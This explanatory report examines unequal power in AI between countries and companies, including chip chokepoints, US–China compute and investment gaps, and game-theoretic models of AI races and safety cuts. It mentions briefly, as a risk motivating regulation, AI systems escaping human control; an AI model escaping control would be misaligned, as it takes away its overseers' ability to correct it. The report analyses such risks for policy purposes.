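# Unequal power and cooperation in AI: how competition between countries and companies shapes safety and regulation

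## What kinds of power do states, companies and others hold in AI?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies compete for customers and staff, and the two governments compete for economic and military advantage. Many of those involved also believe that AI carries serious risks, from criminal misuse to systems that escape human control, and that no company or country can deal with these risks alone. Whether companies and countries can deal with them together depends a good deal on how unequal they are in power, because an arrangement that suits the strongest competitor may leave the others worse off.

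Developers, the organisations that train frontier models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They depend on suppliers of compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs. Some suppliers design or make chips, while cloud companies rent out computing time. National governments buy and fund AI, and can forbid parts of it, usually through regulators that apply a particular law. International bodies such as the United Nations bring governments together but have very little authority themselves. Researchers work out how the models behave. The public votes, uses the models and bears much of the harm when they go wrong.

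*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) quotes the international relations scholar Kenneth Waltz, who held that an actor is powerful to the extent that it affects others more than they affect it. By that definition, a rich company that cannot get chips may be weaker than it looks, so it helps to ask exactly what each actor holds.

### Resources, chokepoints, knowledge and authority

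The most visible kind of power is resources: compute, money and talent. A company that can pay for a vast data centre can train a model that a university department cannot, however good the department's ideas are. Talent differs from compute and money because people can quit. Reis argues that researchers and engineers in AI laboratories have bargaining power because they are in high demand and limited supply, and points to 2018, when Google employees pressed the company to leave Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme. Reis sees some evidence that this sort of resistance has weakened since.

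A chokepoint is a supply that few actors control and others cannot quickly replace. The US government can use a chokepoint in advanced chips without owning any chips itself. Its export controls, which are legal restrictions on supplying goods, software or technology to foreigners, limit how many advanced chips a Chinese developer can buy. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) counts those controls as evidence that some states still have real power over AI.

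Expertise and private information are a third kind of power, and developers have a lot of both. If a company's internal tests show that a new model can help an amateur break into computer networks, the regulator may not find out unless the company chooses or is required to report it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a regulator who cannot judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. They add that developers can also misjudge their own systems, because neural networks are hard to interpret.

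The last kind of power is the authority to make rules. The European Union has this authority, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places legal duties on companies that offer AI in Europe. International bodies have much less. According to a 2024 UN estimate that Chesterman cites, only seven states, the members of the G7 group of rich democracies, had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and a hundred had joined none. In the UN's Global Digital Compact of the same year, governments committed to keeping their digital laws in line with international human rights law, but they only asked technology companies to respect human rights.

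Chesterman's main point is that different actors hold these powers. States can regulate markets and withhold supplies, while a few private firms decide what to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. The public holds little of any of the four powers directly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human performance, until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The poll came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, though a Reuters/Ipsos poll pointed the same way. Developers don't have to act on this view unless a government turns it into a rule.

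### How control of a hub becomes leverage

Chokepoints let a state act on companies and countries far outside its borders. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the best-known account of how this works, predates the present contest over AI. It starts from the way networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to the members with the most connections, which makes those members more attractive to the next newcomer. Eventually most of the traffic passes through a few hubs. Nobody plans this, because businesses are just looking for lower costs. Once they have settled on a hub, a challenger has to persuade many of them to move at the same time.

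Their main case is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. Its users grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

A government with a hold over such a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut a target out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT's records, a copy of which sat in a data centre in Virginia, and used them to trace terrorist money. In 2012 the European Union, partly under American pressure, barred SWIFT from serving listed Iranian banks, and Iran's central bank was among those that lost access to the international payment system. Iran's negotiators then made lifting that ban a top priority in the nuclear talks.

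A state can use a hub on its territory as a source of power only if it also has laws and agencies that allow it to give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman show this with the internet, where so much traffic runs through American companies and cables that the United States could monitor it on an enormous scale. It did not cut other countries off, because it had few legal means of making internet companies do so and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better.

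Liberal scholars of international relations, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, argue by contrast that interdependence runs both ways and that lopsided networks even out as new hubs emerge. The growth of SWIFT is evidence against such evening out over a few decades. Farrell and Newman partly agree with the liberal view over a longer period, since they expect targets to look for ways around these networks. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE off from its suppliers, for instance, the Chinese government began to reconsider its dependence on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman also exclude from their argument markets with many interchangeable suppliers, such as oil. Advanced chips look much more like SWIFT than like oil in this respect, at least while buyers have no alternative suppliers.

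Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the phenomenon by the bargaining advantage it yields. That definition leaves room for rewards. A government that can refuse access to chips can also offer it, so it might use the same chokepoint to punish a rival or to reward one for restraint.

### What cooperation means, and who pays for safety

Cooperation on AI can be as light as publishing a safety finding or sharing a testing method. Voluntary commitments are somewhat more demanding, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that many existing initiatives rest on these or on broad principles. The most demanding form is a common rule that limits every competitor at once, together with verification that they comply. Companies can cooperate in all these ways and still compete for customers as hard as before. Askell and colleagues say that a company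 cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development.

One reason companies and countries might fall short of that level, even when everyone is in danger, is that safety is partly a public good. Economists call a good public when one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out of it, as with a stable climate. A low risk of an AI catastrophe fits this description because it protects everyone, including those who contributed nothing to it. Each company or country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others.

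Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that AI safety only partly fits that description. Knowledge from safety research spreads easily, but the compute, funding and skilled people it requires do not, since a chip running a safety test cannot train the next product at the same time. Some safety work also makes models more capable, so a government that shares it may strengthen a rival.

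Unequal power can help AI safety. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. A great power might pay for safety research for its own benefit and protect smaller countries in the process. But they warn that great powers acting separately may provoke one another into an AI race.

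### Two kinds of dilemma

In a race, each side gains from arriving first and so has a reason to spend less time or effort on safety. Competition in AI need not be a race. Askell and colleagues point out that latecomers often do well, because they can learn from the front-runner's research and see the market more clearly. If being first is worth little, competitors have less reason to cut corners.

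Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, makes the problem precise. Its central idea is the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can gain by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who like different coffee shops but would each rather be together than alone at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, since neither friend gains by leaving alone. An equilibrium is therefore stable, but it is not necessarily the best outcome and is sometimes bad for everybody.

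In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both equilibria.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) illustrate a trust dilemma with numbers in *The Manhattan Trap*. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race; if only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. The value of racing alone determines which game the states are in, since raising it from 2 to 12 would make this a prisoner's dilemma.

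Katzke and Futerman place a low value on winning a race to superintelligence because they think the winner would still face a serious risk of war and of losing control of its own system. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rank mutual restraint above racing while the other side holds back. A government that trusts its engineers and fears its rival would prefer to race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that puts AI models into scenarios built on classic games, includes both rankings. It treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, where defecting alone ranks first, and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts, where mutual cooperation ranks first. The disagreement is mostly about how dangerous winning would be, which game theory cannot settle.

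Which game states are playing still matters for policy, because the two games need different remedies. In a trust dilemma, a state will cooperate if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and verification can provide that confidence without changing anyone's payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance that the other will is greater than one in nine, so even poor verification would be enough. In a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, so cooperation requires changing the payoffs.

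An agreement to change them may run into a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it later.

### A race between unequal players

The textbook versions of these games give both players the same payoffs. In real competition, a leader has more capable AI than a follower, and the two may want different things. In the invented example below, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

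| | Follower restrains | Follower races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader restrains** | 5, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Leader races** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the follower restrains, the leader gets 5 by restraining and 3 by racing, so it restrains. If the follower races, the leader gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing, so it races. The leader therefore has the preferences of a trust dilemma.

The follower's preferences are those of a prisoner's dilemma. If the leader holds back, the follower gets 2 by holding back and 3 by racing. If the leader races, the follower gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it races either way. A real follower might have these preferences because mutual restraint keeps it in second place, while a leader that pauses alone gives it a chance to catch up.

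The leader races because it knows the follower will. The only equilibrium has payoffs of 2 and 1, although both would prefer the 5 and 2 they would get from mutual restraint. Verifying the leader's conduct would not help, because the follower would race even if it were sure the leader had stopped.

Now suppose the leader pays the follower 1.5, but only if both restrain. Mutual restraint then gives each of them 3.5. Either would get 3 by switching to racing alone, so neither switches, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Any payment between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 the follower still prefers to race, and above 2 the leader does. This assumes that what the leader gives up is worth the same to the follower, which may not be true of chips or access to models. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that cooperation becomes more likely when the players can redistribute the gains.

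Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. A player who stops while the other races collects no payment, and its payoff drops from 2 to 1 if it is the leader or from 1 to 0 if it is the follower. The payment has therefore turned the game into a trust dilemma, in which each side will restrain only if it is confident enough that the other will too. The confidence required can be found by comparing the average payoff of each choice. Before the payment, the leader would restrain if it saw more than a one-in-three chance of the follower restraining, while the follower would race however confident it was in the leader. With the payment, each needs to see more than a two-in-three chance of the other restraining, so the follower can now be persuaded, but the leader needs more confidence than before.

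The arrangement can fail if the follower has to dismantle its project before the leader pays. Once the follower cannot easily restart, the leader can keep 5 by not paying, which leaves the follower with 2 instead of the 3 it could have had by racing. A follower that expects this will not stop. This is a commitment problem because the leader, the stronger side, cannot credibly promise to pay.

The result changes again if the leader is more afraid of a race. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost, which falls on both the developer and its rival, and find conditions in which the leader pauses even though the follower races on. In the table, this happens if the leader comes to dread a race more than being overtaken, so that its payoff for restraining alone rises from 1 to, say, 2.5. The leader then restrains whatever the follower does. Without a payment, the follower takes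 advantage by racing, but the payment of 1.5 makes mutual restraint the only equilibrium.

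## How large are the gaps between countries and between companies?

The gap between a leader and a follower partly determines how much the follower could gain by racing and how much the leader risks by holding back. Its size varies a lot by measure. The United States has more than twenty times as much private investment as China and about seven times as much compute, but its best public models are probably only about half a year ahead.

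### Compute by country

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents. They divide the peak number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the figure for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, then multiply by the number of chips. The unit leaves out differences in memory and in how quickly chips exchange data, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may perform differently.

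By this measure, the United States has received about 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China about 10%, counting the chips China makes itself. The rest of the world has received less than a fifth. These estimates come from *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, and are based on customs records and production data. The American share is growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter that uses the same data, puts it at 60–63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but they were less powerful on average.

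These shares count compute by location, which is a poor guide to who uses it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count that gave the United States 75% and China 15%, notes that customers can use many of these systems remotely. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of the compute available to China in November 2026 was in data centres rented abroad, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor. It puts the share at about a third, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents, for the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models. A US rule issued that month is meant to cut off this supply.

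The Chinese figure is also the least certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers have verified. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers also brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 is roughly a third of all the compute China had. Even if China's true share were twice the estimate, the United States would still have more than three times as much compute as China.

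### Estimating a data centre from orbit

In November 2026 Epoch AI used satellite images to compare one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The researchers started from the cooling equipment because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news account, they counted and measured the cooling units, then calculated how much heat these could remove and, from that, how much power the buildings could draw. Four buildings with dense cooling could draw 286 megawatts in total, and three of them were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the signs of a running building, such as coloured smears that turning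 fans leave in the images, water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked in front.

The researchers then estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, based on Huawei's sales and allowing for the delay between selling a chip and installing it. A 910C has about 76% of the computing power of an H100, so the site holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents. If that is 7% of Colossus 2, the American site has nearly 1.2 million.

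Two cross-checks gave similar figures for the site's power: its electrical substation can supply 304 megawatts and its backup generators 230. But these checks can't confirm the number of chips. A half-empty hall may look much like a full one from above, and the estimate relies on a reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger district.

Comparing the two countries' biggest sites can exaggerate the national gap. Colossus 2 has about fourteen times the capacity of Horinger, whereas the United States received about seven times as much compute as China. The site comparison is more useful for showing that China's bottleneck is chips rather than electricity. Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of power as Chinese chips, according to industry figures that Xataka quotes, so a Chinese data centre would deliver about 40% as much compute as an American one with the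 same power supply.

### Chips, money and people

Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia, which designs chips that TSMC makes, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory.

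AI chips need a fast kind of memory, called high-bandwidth memory, to keep their processors supplied with data. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei can use. Epoch AI expects that gap to fall to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but by then Nvidia should also get 9 times as much compute as Huawei out of each gigabyte. Together, these differences would give Nvidia about 99 times as much compute, hence the forecast of 1%. China's share of the world's compute is larger than Huawei's output would suggest because Chinese companies have also bought American chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that these include versions designed to comply with US export controls.

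The widest gap is in private investment. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports $285.9 billion for the United States in 2025, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures exclude Chinese state money. Stanford HAI estimates that China's state-backed investment funds, known as government guidance funds, put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, which would not close the gap unless most of it was spent very late in the period.

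Capital spending is probably a better measure, since it includes what big companies build with their own profits. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, quotes a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies will spend about $764 billion in 2026 and their major Chinese counterparts $102 billion. That is a ratio of 7.5 to 1, close to the ratio for compute.

The American lead in talent is less secure. Stanford HAI counts about 220,500 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, against 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The count excludes China, so it can't be used for the most important comparison here. Segal estimates in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier researchers, though the United States attracts the most talented ones. That attraction may be weakening, since the number of AI researchers and developers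 moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Meanwhile, the number of Chinese papers among the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024.

Organisations in the United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 30 and those in South Korea 5, while Britain, France and Canada had one each. Companies produced 87 of the world's 95 notable models, and universities produced one on their own. These counts measure activity in each country rather than who is ahead. Stanford HAI takes them from a list that researchers compile by hand. A model can qualify for being widely cited or historically significant, and one with authors in two countries counts for both.

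### How many months behind is China?

The capability gap, meaning how far the follower's AI is behind the leader's, is hard to measure directly. Heffernan reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the gap between the United States and China at about 6.5 months. The institute based this estimate on an index of model capabilities and an American advantage of about 16 to 1 in training compute. That advantage alone would give a lead of about 13 months. (This conversion implies that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about thirteenfold a year.) Chinese developers recover about half of the 13 months through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

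The compute figures give a much longer lag. The world's AI compute has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, compute grows sevenfold in about 20 months, so China's total is roughly where the American total stood 20 months earlier. This estimate is rough, but it uses customs and sales data rather than models' test scores.

The two numbers differ mainly because compute is only one input to capability. ChinaTalk expects the gap in models to be narrower than the gap in compute, since a follower can learn from what the leader has tried, distil the leader's models or steal their trained parameters. National compute totals also include chips used to recommend videos or serve customers, which contribute little to a country's best model.

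The two countries look even closer on a third measure. On the Arena website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The Next Web reports the gap as 2.7% and contrasts it with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but a percentage of an Arena score means little because the scale has no natural zero.

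These votes reflect everyday chatbot questions, and the gap can be wider on harder tasks. Heffernan mentions a joint US-UK assessment that found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the latest American models in cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Tests of public models also exclude models that developers keep for internal use. If American developers hold back their best models for longer than Chinese developers do, the real lead is longer than 6.5 months.

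Even if we knew the exact lead in months, we wouldn't know how much each country gets out of AI. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, The Next Web reports, and its cheap open-weight models often top the usage rankings on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Yet Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Heavy use of cheap models doesn't bring in much money for their developers, though it may still help the businesses that use them. According to Segal, many governments outside the two leading countries hope that using AI across the economy will matter at least as much as inventing it.

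### Gaps between developers

The gaps between the largest American developers are smaller than the gap between the United States and China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of these developers was using in December 2025 for research, training and running its models.

| Developer | Middle estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
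| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates compute from power capacity and spending, running a model many times with different plausible values. The researchers know most about OpenAI, which has published its data-centre power for three years running. For Google DeepMind, they have to guess how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products, so DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI. The table covers no Chinese developers, but all the rented capacity that ChinaTalk considers usable for frontier training in China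 comes to about as much as Anthropic had alone.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter.

### Public money

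Governments have far less to spend on AI. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That is about fifteen times the US government's budget for AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, which Segal reports was about $3.3 billion. Stanford HAI puts public AI contracts in Europe at about $3.7 billion for 2013 to 2024, an amount OpenAI will spend on compute in about 27 days at its 2026 rate.

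Very little of this public money goes to testing frontier models. The American total for the same twelve years, $20.4 billion, covers AI contracts and grants of every kind, from software purchases to university research. The institutes and regulators that test models therefore have much less than this to spend, while the companies they examine spend tens of billions.

Governments have some compute, but private clusters make up most of the world's large-scale capacity. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or partly public AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia, 41 in North America and 85 in China. These counts don't reflect the size of the machines.

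The US Congress increasingly gets its expert testimony on AI from the companies it might regulate. Industry supplied 37% of the witnesses on AI at congressional hearings in 2025, up from 13% in 2017, while the academic share fell to 15%.

### Is power concentrating?

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated in the United States and in five companies, although the company figures are incomplete. Use of compute may become more concentrated too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled. If two companies with 20% of the total kept growing at OpenAI's rate while the total kept tripling, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

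That calculation is an illustration. Once the two companies used most of the world's compute, they could grow only as fast as the industry made chips. To keep quadrupling, capital spending would have to more than double every year, and the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. The companies' growth would then have to slow unless AI itself greatly sped up the economy.

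For now, the five developers in the table account for about half of AI compute or less. The middle estimates for the five add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation at the time. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, recommendation systems, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, argues that policymakers are too quick to assume that a few companies will keep their power. Even the largest companies at the frontier, which may look like an oligopoly, depend on suppliers of chips, cloud computing and energy. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups that broke into a sector dominated by a few giants, and the potential profits give others a strong reason to try the same. Businesses that want to build AI into their products can already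 choose from thousands of models on the Hugging Face repository, many of them open-weight. As those models improve, AI could become a cheap commodity, which would shift bargaining power to buyers.

Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a small model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. In 2025, unrestricted open weights were the second most common way of releasing a notable model, after access through the developer's own servers.

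The argument from suppliers is weaker, because the suppliers are oligopolies as well. CERRE concedes that a handful of firms dominate processors, memory and cloud computing. So the industry as a whole is more like a group of very large companies that need one another than a dispersed market. Anthropic, for instance, has agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Such dependence stops any single company from acting alone, but it doesn't give smaller companies much of a say. Smaller companies can use open-weight models, but they still need chips to run them for millions of users. It may also be relevant that Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, are among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's project, although the paper's conclusions are its author's own.

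CERRE argues only that power could disperse, and accepts that a few firms will stay ahead if scale remains decisive. Much depends on how much more the best model is worth than a cheap one that is six months behind. The difference is small for drafting routine letters. But customers and governments may pay almost anything for the best model if they need to find security flaws before an attacker does or speed up AI research, and only the companies with the most compute can supply it.

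## Why do competitors race when they share the danger?

If the best AI model is worth far more than the second best, a developer has a reason to hurry even when hurrying makes a disaster more likely for everyone, including itself. Many later formal models of this problem build on one that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016.

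### Cutting safety to get ahead

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability reflects its talent, money and other resources, and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. Each team also chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins.

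The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, worth 0 to every team. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01. Since winning is worth about 0.8 on average, the team gains 0.008. The cut also makes a disaster 0.01 more likely if the team wins, which happens half the time, so the team loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss for either team, so both keep cutting until the two are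 equal, at a safety level of 0.5. Each team is then no more likely to win than if both had been completely safe, but the risk of disaster is 50% instead of zero.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when the maximum capability is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
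| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. In the first row, a team that knows its capability is only 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.1. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes more risks the closer the second team is in capability. Whether private or public knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity. When enmity is 0.5, the teams are safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

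In the table, more teams mean more risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and precautions are a small handicap compared with differences in capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

Teams could reduce enmity by sharing the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) analyses a promise by every developer to give part of any enormous profit from AI to good causes. If the teams value those causes as highly as their own success, giving away half the prize halves their enmity. For two teams with public capabilities and an initial enmity of 1, this lowers the risk from 67% to 42%. But this solution has its own commitment problem, because the winner might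 be powerful enough to break its promise.

### Two reasons to hurry

Armstrong and colleagues have their teams choose only once, so their model can't show how much a race speeds up development. The economist Li Gan adds time in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which follows three companies through a "takeoff period". This period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company always uses 5% of its compute for safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

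Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower company knows more about controlling its models when it reaches each level of capability. It also spends longer at each dangerous level. In the main scenario, delay reduces the overall risk because the benefit of the extra knowledge is greater than the danger of the extra time.

A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys all their businesses. If there is no catastrophe, each company keeps a business worth 1, and one of them also wins a prize worth 3 for commercial leadership. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the prize. A company that arrives a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance, instead of a third.

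Each company therefore has two reasons to go faster than is best for the industry as a whole. The first is what Gan calls the hazard externality, which arises because a company's speed endangers all three businesses but the company counts only the danger to its own. The second is that the companies are competing for the prize. A company that speeds up alone raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, but if all of them speed up equally, nobody's chances improve.

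If one of the three companies waits another month, that lowers its expected payoff by about 2.75%: 0.25% because the money comes later and 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize get worse. Waiting makes all three companies safer, but the company counts only its own third of that benefit, so it waits only if the total benefit is at least three times its loss, or about 8.3% of one company's payoff. If a common rule makes all three wait, nobody's odds change and each company loses only the 0.25%. Each also benefits from the others' caution, so another month is worthwhile whenever it brings each company a benefit of more than 0.25%.

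That difference greatly affects the pace. The table shows the results for Gan's main scenario, including the cases where only one of the two reasons applies. Gan does not report a length for the case where companies bear the full hazard, but the model's formula for arrival dates gives about 37 months.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
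| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company bears the full hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Arriving early does not help win the prize, but the hazard externality remains | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A company that uses only 0.06% of its compute for research can still be doing a substantial amount. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. By the end, 0.06% is more than all the compute the company had at the start.

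### How much of the risk comes from the contest?

Racing adds 69 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe compared with a common rule. Removing the contest alone would cut the risk by 63 points, or 91% of that increase. If companies already bore the full hazard of their own research, the risk would be 33%, and removing the contest would then cut it by 27 points, or 39% of the original increase. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65% of the increase to the contest.

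The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. If a company counts only a third of the benefit of waiting, that benefit must be three times as large to offset whatever the company loses by waiting, including any drop in its chance of winning the prize.

Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%. The gap between racing and a common rule is then 21 points. The contest explains 69% of that gap if it is removed first and 20% if it is removed second, for an average of 44%. So the contest is the larger cause when AI is very dangerous, but the hazard externality is slightly larger when the danger is more moderate. A rule that made companies pay for the danger they create would still leave the contest in place.

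### Restraint by one company, and open publication

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. If one company limits its research to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, whereas the same limit on all three would lower it to 52%. A joint promise to hold back wouldn't last, because each company would gain by breaking it. The voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

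Open publication works much better, at least in the ideal case where every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. The hazard externality disappears too. A company's extra research brings everyone's arrival forward by the same amount and raises the danger in proportion, so the company faces the same trade-off as the whole industry. The companies slow to the pace a common rule would set, without being forced.

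Gan says that real publication falls short of this. A company that delays publication keeps its head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private can still use it to get ahead. The model also leaves out the fact that foreign rivals can read what the companies publish. This omission is serious if the leading companies are all in one country and the main follower is in another.

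This result is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information adds to the risk, because the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are but not what methods they use. Still, their finding may not hold in a race that lasts for months. Gan cites a model by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slow pace. This is probably because a company that can't see its rival's progress can't tell whether the rival is holding back.

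### What the figures depend on

The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are assumptions from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, which offered them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing companies would spend half their compute on research, and then calculated how much a head start must improve a company's odds for it to choose that. The model is therefore not evidence that companies race this hard. It shows that if they do, and if AI is this dangerous, impatience and the hazard externality can't be the whole explanation. Those two alone would make a company wait whenever the benefit was above 0.75%, and 8.3% was available at that speed.

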